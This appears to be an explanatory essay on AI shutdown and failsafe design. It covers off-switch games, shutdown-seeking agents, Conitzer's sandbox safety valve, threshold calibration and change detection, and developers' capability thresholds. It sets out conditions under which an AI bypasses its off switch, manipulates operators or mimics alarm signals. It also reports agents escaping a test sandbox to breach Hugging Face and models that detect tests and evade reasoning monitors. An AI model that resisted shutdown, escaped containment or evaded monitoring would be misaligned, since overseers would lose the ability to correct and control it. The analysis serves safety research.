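The coffee robot treats its goal as certain, so it learns nothing from a person's decision to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. The action is worth $U$ to her, an amount the robot does not know, and switching off is worth zero.

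*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Russell's in which Rob, a robot assistant, can either book an expensive hotel for Alice or ask her first. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. If Rob books without asking, the expected value is 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice will approve, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she rejects it and the result is zero. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Rob does better by letting her decide.

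Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general for a person who always decides correctly. Compared with the better of acting at once and switching off, the robot gains

$$\Delta = \min\{E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\}$$

by deferring. The first term is the expected benefit of the good outcomes and the second is the expected harm of the bad ones. In Rob's case they are 18 and 8, so the gain is 8. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either way.

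The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about $U$. Suppose a faulty switch cancelled 40 per cent of bookings at random. Waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, so Rob would do better to bypass the switch. The same problem arises when the person decides badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

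Uncertainty matters even more when people make mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when a person has limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't always enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that an AI with private information may avoid shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less.

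### Why deference is not guaranteed

Neth gives two reasons why an AI in Rob's position might not defer. The simpler one is that Alice's answer may be misleading. She might say the wrong thing, Rob might mishear her, or she might deceive herself about what she wants.

Suppose Rob is now fairly confident and thinks that the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, which is only slightly better. If her answer is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, asking is worth

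$$0.9(1-\epsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\epsilon \times 5 = 40.5 - 41\epsilon.$$

This falls below 40 when $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2 per cent, and Rob then does better by booking without asking. In the earlier example, where Rob was much less sure, asking remains better until the error rate reaches about 31 per cent. Asking therefore stops being the better choice at a much lower error rate when the system is confident.

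The same calculation applies to a failsafe if its verdict replaces Alice's answer. A false alarm then corresponds to a mistaken rejection, and a missed failure to a mistaken approval. Of the 41 points in the formula, 40.5 come from mistaken rejections and only 0.5 from mistaken approvals. False alarms therefore give a confident system most of its reason to bypass its failsafe. Missed failures hardly affect the choice, because the system would have gone ahead anyway. In this example, even the 2 per cent false-alarm rate that Nghiem and colleagues measured for their seven-trait monitor on safe checkpoints would be too high.

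Neth's other reason is that an AI may not value learning about people's preferences at all. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good shows that free information never lowers the expected result of a decision, but it assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information that could mislead it. Correct updating is also too demanding to compute in general, so an advanced AI might sometimes refuse information because it realises that it could make mistakes.

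Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably overrule Alice when she is probably mistaken, if his initial beliefs are sound. But those beliefs are presumably as hard to specify as the right goal, and the game was supposed to make deference safe without such precision. A mistake could also be permanent. In another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change turns the sky orange forever, and a confident Rob might carry it out without asking. Neth's argument shows that deference is not guaranteed, but an AI that is very unsure of people's wishes may still defer most of the time.

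### Why indifference is hard to achieve

Another approach is to make a system indifferent to shutdown. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves theorems that suggest this is difficult. Under seemingly mild conditions, an agent with even a slight preference for staying on will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button, and one with even a slight preference for shutdown will try to cause it. The agent leaves the button alone only if its preferences are exactly balanced.

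One of these conditions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button and cares only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad objects that a request to shut down can change the agent's preferences. The request is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that respects people's wishes would also care whether it had ignored the request. An automatic trip could be similar evidence, provided the agent considers the failsafe reliable.

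Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In one example from Thorstad's discussion of this work, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent learns to extend the run so it can collect more coins, while the neutral agent chooses between the two lengths at random. Thorstad objects that choosing at random sacrifices useful work, and that the loss grows with the number of coins available in the longer run.

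### Making shutdown the goal

If exact balance is difficult, it may be safer to give a system a clear preference for shutdown. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows how this preference can follow from the sign of the rewards. In its idealised model, an agent that is shut down receives no more rewards, so its total from then on is zero. If the agent expects three more rewards of 0.5, staying on is worth 1.5 and it avoids shutdown. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying on is worth −1.5 and the agent seeks shutdown. The subtraction doesn't change which of two tasks of equal length the agent prefers.

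Martin and colleagues suggest that an agent that seeks its own destruction could work as a tripwire without a stated condition, because it would shut itself down as soon as it was competent enough to do so. They describe the proposal as tentative, because their idealised agents are impossible to compute and such an agent is dangerous in itself. Designers would have to give it a reasonably safe way to shut down.

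Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, develop this into a proposal for useful systems. Shutdown is the AI's only final goal, but its surroundings prevent it from reaching that goal until it gains a dangerous ability. If its designers are worried about hacking, for example, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe protected by cryptographic codes and offer access in return for completed tasks. The AI has to work for access unless it can break the codes, in which case it will open the safe and shut down.

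They argue that shutdown is easier to define and to finish than human flourishing. An AI whose goal is to make at least 1,000 paperclips can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, so it might keep counting them or make more, using ever more resources. An AI that has shut down can't do anything more to make sure it succeeded.

The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. It might behave dangerously because that is the fastest way to make them press the shutdown button. It could also imitate the warning signs that an ordinary failsafe monitors, for instance by giving repetitive answers to trigger an entropy alarm.

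Goldstein and Robinson reply that operators could answer misbehaviour with a slow shutdown. They would cut the AI's computing power until it could no longer do harm, but stop just short of the full shutdown it seeks. The AI would then reach shutdown sooner by doing its assigned work. This is a good reply if the operators still control the computing power and notice the misbehaviour in time. It also shows that an automatic halt can reward misbehaviour by giving such an AI what it wants.

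They acknowledge other limits. The AI may learn a goal its designers didn't intend, or its goal may change. It may also resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, since without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

### Conitzer's safety valve

In Conitzer's design, the AI's primary goal is to shut down, and if it can't, its next goal is to be helpful to people. He also considers giving it only the shutdown goal and promising to shut it down after it has done reasonable work, as Goldstein and Robinson do.

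The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The designers make the outer barrier as difficult and slow to break as they can. They deliberately make the inner barrier weak, so that an AI with any ability that would worry them can break it. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button sits between the two barriers. The AI knows about this setup and does its useful work through a limited channel, such as text messages.

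The designers need a way through the inner barrier for each ability that worries them. If they fear the AI gaining unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a public website and have the barrier open once the AI visits it. If they fear manipulation, they can set puzzles about what people believe or intend, since solving these should be easier than manipulating a real person. An AI that can do neither stays inside and works on the fallback goal.

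This gives the AI a reason to set off its own tripwire. With an ordinary tripwire, developers look for signs of danger that a capable AI may have reason to hide. Here the AI benefits from using a new ability to reach the button, which reveals the ability. As long as it keeps the shutdown goal, greater capability makes the tripwire more likely to work. The signal comes when the AI can open the inner barrier, and the lead time is how long remains until the point of no return, when it can cause serious harm outside.

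The valve covers only the loss of outside control. A collapsing model becomes less capable and therefore less able to open the barrier. It would therefore need a separate failsafe that doesn't depend on the model to detect its own faults. Over-optimisation can also do harm without giving the system any new ability.

### The four assumptions

Conitzer describes an AI's abilities by a list of numbers, called a capabilities vector. Suppose there are two abilities, hacking and persuasion, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and an AI at (8, 7) would be dangerous. His informal theorem is that nobody will ever create a dangerous AI if four assumptions hold for every dangerous vector:

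- **The barrier opens early enough.** There is a vector that is lower in every ability, say (5, 4), at which an AI can already open the inner barrier. Any AI with greater abilities can open it too.
- **People try a weaker AI first.** They try one in between, say (6, 5), and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
- **The weaker AI shuts down.** It immediately opens the barrier and presses the button.
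- **People then stop.** They create no stronger AI.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose somebody creates the dangerous AI at (8, 7). People must already have tried the one at (6, 5). Its abilities exceed (5, 4), so it could open the barrier, and by assumption it did so and shut down. People then stopped creating stronger AIs, so nobody can have created the one at (8, 7).

The conclusion can fail if any of the assumptions is false. For example, if the designers protect the barrier only with hacking puzzles, an AI at (2, 8) could be dangerously persuasive and still be unable to reach the button. The website might solve this problem, because a persuasive AI could talk somebody into visiting it, but the designers have to anticipate every other dangerous ability too.

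Abilities might also jump. If developers go straight from (4, 3) to (9, 8), the first AI that can open the barrier is already dangerous. It may still press the button, but people's safety now depends on it doing so. Testing an AI at (9, 3) beforehand would not have helped, because it is too weak at persuasion to count as in between the two.

The AI in between might fail to shut down even though it can. Suppose earlier training taught it to finish every task it starts, so the AI at (6, 5) leaves the barrier closed until its work is done. The developers don't see the failsafe trip, so they conclude that they are still below the danger level and build the AI at (8, 7).

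Finally, people might carry on even if the valve works perfectly. A company whose AI shuts down at (6, 5) could decide that the barrier is too sensitive and train a stronger AI. Even if that company stopped, a competitor could train one, so the assumption has to hold for everyone who might build such an AI.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and intends the theorem to show how much has to go right. He also notes that adding the valve to other safety measures could do harm, because it might shut down a powerful AI that would have been good for people. If the designers overlook an ability, the valve could still help if the AI happens to gain a different ability first that opens the barrier.

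### Objections to the valve

The AI might shut itself down in a harmful way, for example by blowing up the world. It might also create other AIs first to make sure it stays off. Conitzer proposes making the button by far the easiest way to shut down and specifying that the AI should shut down quickly and gracefully. Research on limiting an AI's side effects could help define "gracefully".

The exact goal matters too. An AI whose only goal is to press the button might press it without shutting down, then gather resources so that it can press it again. If the only goal is to shut down, the AI might choose some other method. Conitzer suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down.

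An AI might delay its own shutdown to help similar AIs shut down. Under some theories of rational choice, its decision to help is evidence that the others will do the same for it. Giving the AI a goal of shutting down without help from other AIs might remove this reason to delay.

Suppose shutdown is worth 1,000 points to the AI, an hour of useful work is worth 1 point, and both lose 1 per cent of their value for each hour of waiting. Once the AI can reach the button, it should press it at once, because working for another hour gains 1 point but loses 10 by delaying shutdown. While it can't reach the button, spending an hour trying to break out is worthwhile only if the chance of success is more than about 0.1 per cent. After a few failed attempts, the AI may do better to work, which is what Conitzer hopes for.

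The designers have to set the values of shutdown and work within a range. If shutdown took absolute priority, even a tiny chance of breaking out would justify trying forever. If the operators made the AI more productive by raising the value of work above 10 points an hour, it would do better to keep working and never press the button. Even if the designers choose values within the range, training may not give the AI exactly those values.

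People might also come to depend on an AI that works for years and then discovers how to shut itself down. Conitzer suggests using puzzles that an AI either solves straight away or never solves, so that a shutdown is likely to come early. If the damage from the shutdown were not too immediate, people could return to an older, slightly weaker AI. But if a widely published discovery had made the shutdown possible, the older AI might be able to use it too.

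The objection with the weakest reply is that operators may keep raising the inner barrier. Suppose it opens at level 5 and an AI becomes dangerous at level 8. Each shutdown interrupts profitable work, so the operators raise the barrier to 6 and later to 7, reasoning each time that the last AI did no harm. After the next increase, to 8, any AI that can reach the button is already dangerous. Conitzer's design can't make operators study each shutdown before restarting the system, and he points out that other methods that rely on shutting an AI down after a warning have the same weakness.

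## Where should the threshold be set when the limit is unknown?

When engineers know how a system behaves, they can calculate the last moment at which a failsafe can safely trip. For most AI failures nobody can calculate this, so the threshold has to depend on how quickly the signal builds up, how rare real failures are and how much disruption a false alarm causes. The less disruptive the first response is, the earlier the failsafe can trip.

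### Calculating the limit

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at speed $v$. An automatic brake takes a time $\tau$ to respond and then slows the car at a rate $a$. The car stops after travelling

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 1 second and braking of 5 m/s², this is 20 + 40 = 60 metres, so the brake must trip at least 60 metres from the wall. At 30 metres per second it must trip at 120 metres. If a wet road halves the braking, the distance at the original speed becomes 100 metres. An engineer who is unsure about the road should assume that it is wet, because tripping 40 metres early costs a little time and tripping 40 metres late costs the car. (An error in the computed peak of a proxy curve is lopsided in the same way.)

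*Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) describes rules for self-driving cars that use this kind of calculation. Each car keeps far enough from the car in front to stop in time even if that car brakes as hard as physics allows. In a simplified version, if the car in front is also travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 m/s², it stops within 25 metres, so a gap of 35 metres is enough. If every car obeys the rules, one can prove that they never collide. Within those limits, a learned driving program can control the car in any way, and nobody has to understand how the program works.

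The same idea works for systems other than cars. The recoverable set contains every state from which some course of action still avoids failure, and its edge is the point of no return. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics, studies such sets. To find the edge, let $\ell(s)$ be the margin in state $s$, meaning the distance from failure, which becomes negative once failure occurs. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to $f(s,a)$, the value of the state is

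$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}.$$

The value is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it takes the best possible actions from now on. When the car is 50 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second with its brake not yet triggered, its margin is 50 metres. Its value is −10, because it will hit the wall even if the brake triggers now. A monitor that tracked only the margin would not detect this.

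The Simplex architecture, an established design for control systems, uses the recoverable set to decide when to intervene. A complex controller normally runs the system. It performs well, but nobody can fully verify it, so a simple, trusted controller stands ready to take over while it can still bring the system to safety. The threshold therefore depends on what the fallback can do as well as on the danger. A simple fallback that can only brake before a wall must take over sooner than one that can also steer around it.

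### Learning where recovery ends

Few systems have equations as simple as a braking car's. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tried to learn the recoverable set from examples instead.

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) worked with a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets. A sharp tug on the bottom of the bag can make a spill unavoidable before any sweets have visibly spilled. The team trained a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after each action, and a classifier that recognises failures. They computed $V$ from the model's predictions, so the robot did not have to learn by spilling thousands of bags. When $V$ shows that the robot is about to leave the recoverable set, a safety program overrides it. The monitor reached an F1 score of 0.984, and the safety program reduced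 failures by 63.6 per cent compared with a robot trained only by imitation.

The method's theoretical assurance covers only the data used to train the world model and the classifier. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model trained without data on a robot entering a particular danger zone. When the simulated robot entered it, the model predicted that the robot would jump straight back to safety. A learned limit can thus be most wrong about failures that nobody has yet recorded, which are the ones a failsafe most needs to prevent.

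In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language-model agents. In one test, a shopping agent had to bring a cart under $50 before checkout, with time to remove at most five items. If the cart held six items at $30 and one at $5, removing five of the $30 items would leave $35. But if the agent removed the $5 item first, the lowest total it could reach would be $60, so that removal would be the point of no return, even though it brings the total closer to the budget.

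The guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that learned from simulated outcomes when to intervene and what to do instead. In a driving simulation, it reached the goal in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A version with direct access to the simulator's true state still failed in 13.2 per cent. GPT-5, which had no training for the task and used minimal reasoning, failed in 59.4 per cent. In the shopping test, ReGuard succeeded from seven of the eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without training for the task.

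Pandya's team also trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a failure. Pairing it with a good recovery program hardly raised the success rate, because the monitor often tripped when recovery was no longer possible. ReGuard tripped earlier but overestimated how often its own fallback would work. It detected only 56 per cent of the actions after which that fallback would fail. The method also needs a simulator that reliably shows the outcomes, and many agent tasks lack one.

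ReGuard's definition of failure is fixed in advance. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a robot filter that lets operators specify a new definition with an image while the robot is in use. A calibrated threshold then sets how similar a situation must be to that image to count as a failure.

A learned filter also needs a threshold for its score. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from examples of unsafe actions. With $n$ examples and an acceptable miss rate of $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$th lowest score among them, where $k$ is $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down. With 199 examples and a miss rate of 5 per cent, this is the tenth-lowest score. The filter refuses any action that scores at or above the threshold. If a new unsafe action comes from the same distribution as the examples,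 it has at most a 5 per cent chance of getting through, even if the filter is poor.

The method needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ examples, which means 99 for a miss rate of 1 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent. A simulator can easily supply these, but nobody has 999 examples of an AI escaping human control, and a new case might not resemble earlier ones.

Calibration limits missed failures but not false alarms. A filter that can't distinguish certain safe actions from unsafe ones must refuse both to catch the unsafe ones. Suppose we group actions that the filter can't distinguish, and 150 of 1,000 safe actions share a group with an unsafe one. Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter which treats all actions in a group the same way and catches every unsafe action in the data must refuse at least those 150, or 15 per cent of the safe actions. A better sensor can lower this minimum, but changing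 the threshold can't. In their navigation test, a separate network trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions.

### How quickly a monitor can detect a change

Without equations or examples of failure, a failsafe can still look for a change from normal behaviour. Statisticians call this sequential change detection. A standard method, CUSUM, adds up the evidence from each new reading $x_t$:

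$$W_t = \max\left\{0,\ W_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right\}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability density of the reading before the change and $p_1$ is its density after. The failsafe trips when $W$ passes a threshold. Because $W$ can't fall below zero, a long run of normal readings does not delay the response to new evidence.

Suppose the readings normally have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the change raises the mean to 0.5. Each reading then adds $0.5x - 0.125$ to the sum. Before the change the sum loses 0.125 per step on average, and afterwards it gains 0.125. This gain is the information per step, $D$, measured by the same KL divergence that Gao and colleagues used for distance in training. If the designers accept one false alarm every $A$ steps on average, the average delay in detecting a change is roughly

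$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln A}{D}.$$

With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the delay is 9.21/0.125, or about 74 steps. If the failsafe has only 50 steps, the formula implies accepting a false alarm about every 500 steps. The formula is most accurate when false alarms are extremely rare, and here it overstates the delay, as a closer approximation shows:

| Average steps between false alarms | Delay from the formula | Delay from the closer approximation |
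|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 74 | 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 111 | 86 |

The closer approximation gives an average delay of about 50 steps with one false alarm per 10,000. But a large minority of changes would take longer than that to detect, so 74 steps is still a sensible figure for planning.

In both columns, making false alarms 20 times rarer, from one in 500 steps to one in 10,000, adds only about 24 steps to the delay. A stronger signal shortens the delay more than a lower threshold does, because the information per step grows with the square of the shift. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the formula gives a delay of 18 steps for a shift of one standard deviation and 295 steps for a quarter of a standard deviation.

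The calculation assumes that designers know what readings will look like after the change and that each reading is independent of the last. Near a tipping point, successive readings become more alike, so each new one adds less information. A change may also be harmless, such as a new kind of task. The formula gives the delay but not the lead time. Without the lead time, designers can't work backwards from a deadline, so they can only decide how many false alarms to tolerate and accept the resulting delay.

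### When real failures are rare

Suppose one training run in 1,000 becomes dangerous. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the safe ones. In 100,000 runs, it catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones but also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 4.5 per cent of its alarms are real, even though both error rates seem low. For half of the alarms to be real, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 per cent.

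Whether 4.5 per cent is good enough depends on what the monitor does when it trips. The 2,093 trips prevent 95 failures, so they are worthwhile if a failure does more than about 22 times as much harm as a trip. If a trip pauses training for an hour and a failure would ruin a month's training, the monitor is well worth using, but if every trip throws away the month's training, it does more harm than good. A low threshold therefore suits a mild, reversible response, and a drastic response needs better evidence.

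A second check can supply that evidence. If an independent test with the same error rates examines every flagged run, about 90 dangerous runs and 40 safe ones remain, so 69 per cent of the final trips are real. The second test also misses about five more failures, and the gain shrinks if both tests make the same mistakes. OpenAI has a layered system of this kind, and Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the system's first screen tolerates false alarms to catch more real cases. Monitoring also adds computing overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts at about 20 per cent for OpenAI's new monitoring.

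This comparison of losses does not work for a catastrophe. If designers treat the loss as infinite, any chance of failure justifies a halt, and the system never runs. They need an upper estimate of both the probability and the damage, and for new kinds of failure that estimate is largely guesswork.

### Moving limits, staged warnings and pauses

When nobody can calculate a limit, one option is to impose an arbitrary one. Manheim's example is the circuit breaker in financial markets, which limits how far prices can move. A circuit breaker requires no theory of how markets work, but for the same reason it gives little assurance, and traders can still cause damaging swings within the limit.

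Manheim proposes a "dynamic safety envelope" as a compromise between such a breaker and a provable limit. Automated systems, possibly with human help, monitor the situation and adjust the limits. In his example, a program bans accounts that spread automated propaganda and learns from live data. An opponent could feed it misleading messages so that it bans innocent people. If a change detector detects a shift in the accounts' behaviour, the program either stops or leaves the new data out of its training until someone has reviewed them. People examine only unusual cases, at their own pace. A regulator or an industry body could set the limits instead of the company running the system. Manheim calls the proposal a stopgap, and in 2018 he knew of no system that worked this way.

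An envelope based on recent behaviour can miss a slow change. Suppose it trips when a reading rises more than 10 per cent above last week's average. A reading that rises 5 per cent a week never trips it, but doubles in about 14 weeks. Designers can catch such a change by also comparing the reading with a fixed baseline that only people can change.

Another option is to give a warning well before the limit. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-45° Law*, distinguish red lines, beyond which an AI could cause irreversible catastrophe, from yellow lines, which mark the approach to a red line. One red line is an AI's ability to replicate or improve itself autonomously. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stricter assurance than the basic tests that suffice below it. The position paper doesn't specify how far apart the lines should be.

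The distance needed between the yellow and red lines depends on how fast developers can react. If they test every three months and need another two to build safeguards, the yellow line must be at least five months of progress below the red one. If progress then doubles in speed, the same gap lasts only two and a half months, so the yellow line can become too close even if neither line moves. A yellow line also doesn't solve the original problem, because someone who can't locate the red line can't be sure that the yellow one comes before it.

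A pause is useful even when both lines are uncertain, because developers can save a training run's state and resume later, losing little but time. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, and The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1. Developers can also pause without waiting for an alarm. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Regular pauses for testing need no threshold, but they help only against failures that develop more slowly than the interval between them. A pause is also a poor first response for a system that must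 keep working, such as one steering a car.

### The objection that nobody can find the edge

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superhuman AI. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page of its online supplement, argues that we can't, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. AI development might get out of control once AIs can automate all of AI research, and this could happen quietly in a laboratory without any earlier scare. The brains of chimpanzees and humans differ mainly in size, by about a factor of four, and someone who looked only at the brains could not have told that one species would walk on the moon. The page argues that AI engineers can't predict the specific abilities of a new system before running it either, and compares humanity's situation to sprinting towards a cliff in the dark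 and fog.

The objection is strong against anyone who bases a threshold on a record without accidents. If developers have made an AI more capable 20 times without a disaster, and each increase carries the same risk, the next one could still have up to about a 14 per cent chance of causing a disaster (at 95 per cent confidence). If the risk grows with capability, the chance could be even higher.

But a driver in fog can avoid a wall without knowing where it is, as long as she can stop within the distance she can see. With the brakes described above and visibility of 30 metres, the highest safe speed is about 13 metres per second. The equivalent for AI would be to limit each increase in ability to what the latest tests can show to be safe, and to leave enough time to stop.

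This reply works only if tests can predict problems some way ahead, which is the main point of disagreement. The evidence is mixed. Dong could forecast when an ability would appear in small models, but Zhao and colleagues found no reliable way to predict failed training runs. Developers can also test only for the abilities and failures they think of. And tests become less informative when a model detects that it is being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from November 2026, showed more signs of detecting tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

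Another reply is to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that the next step is safe instead of waiting for signs of danger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation, or a safety case, before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unforeseen complexity. This reply also depends on visibility, since a safety case can't be more reliable than the tests it is based on.

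One reason to start testing before release is that a system could fail unnoticed inside a laboratory. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and that a system with hidden goals might gather resources there without anyone noticing. They recommend that safety policies explicitly cover internal use and require tests for hidden goals before that use begins.

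The objection therefore holds for thresholds set just short of a guessed limit. It is weaker against advancing in slow, tested steps, provided that the tests give some warning of the limit. Without that warning, the system cannot safely advance at any speed.

### Thresholds that developers have set

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its thresholds on a model's abilities. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains Critical, the higher of the framework's two cybersecurity levels. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human involvement. The framework then requires safeguards even during development and calls for halting further development until the developers have specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

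In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached this level. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it had. OpenAI had written the definition in advance, but needed further tests of the finished model to establish that Astra met it. Constantin reports that OpenAI also began rewriting the framework after Astra came close to the threshold. The new version may well be stricter, but a limit offers less protection if its owner can rewrite it as a model approaches it.

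By October 27, GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs a tenth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra, had also reached Critical, and OpenAI released it to its paying users. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version, Sol, did the same in November. OpenAI tightened their restrictions and acknowledged that this hampers some legitimate security research. These releases are consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards rather than a permanent stop. But Conitzer's assumption that people build nothing stronger after a trip doesn't hold here.

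OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. It also mentions that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

A competitor's progress can weaken such a commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its February 2026 policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Whether crossing the threshold leads to a halt then depends on competitors' progress as well as on the danger.

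OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposed shared standards partly for this reason. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main criterion would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, but it proposed no number.

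Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability that a model gives each token of the actual text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Suppose two models give the same passage a probability of $2^{-800}$, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 200. The first has a perplexity of $2^8 = 256$ and the second $2^4 = 16$, although they predict the passage equally well. InfoCom, again citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's own figures either. A shared threshold would need at least the same test text and a correction for token length.

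It also matters who decides that a model has crossed a threshold. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI is giving four outside organisations access to its internal models and monitoring systems, shortly after California sued it over alleged losses of control. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether the models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

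### The Hugging Face timeline

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack took place from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. Earlier signs included agents using an internal system in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July, according to OpenAI's incident report. But no threshold could have stopped the attack, because OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were not running during the hacking tests.

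OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that a system OpenAI introduced in November cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If the breach counts as the point of no return, recognizing the escape and stopping the model would have taken a small part of the time between the escape and the breach, even if people had taken hours to decide.

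The response was also quick in a real case in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The 11-day pause in training followed.

The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI ran it after learning what the attack looked like, and the recorded agents could not react to the new monitors. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the result. An early alert also means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting, since a monitor that raises alerts constantly will raise one early in any attack.

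The next incident may also leave less than 30 hours to respond. OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. If a later model did the same things in an hour, an alert after 30 minutes would leave people only 30 minutes to understand it and order a stop.
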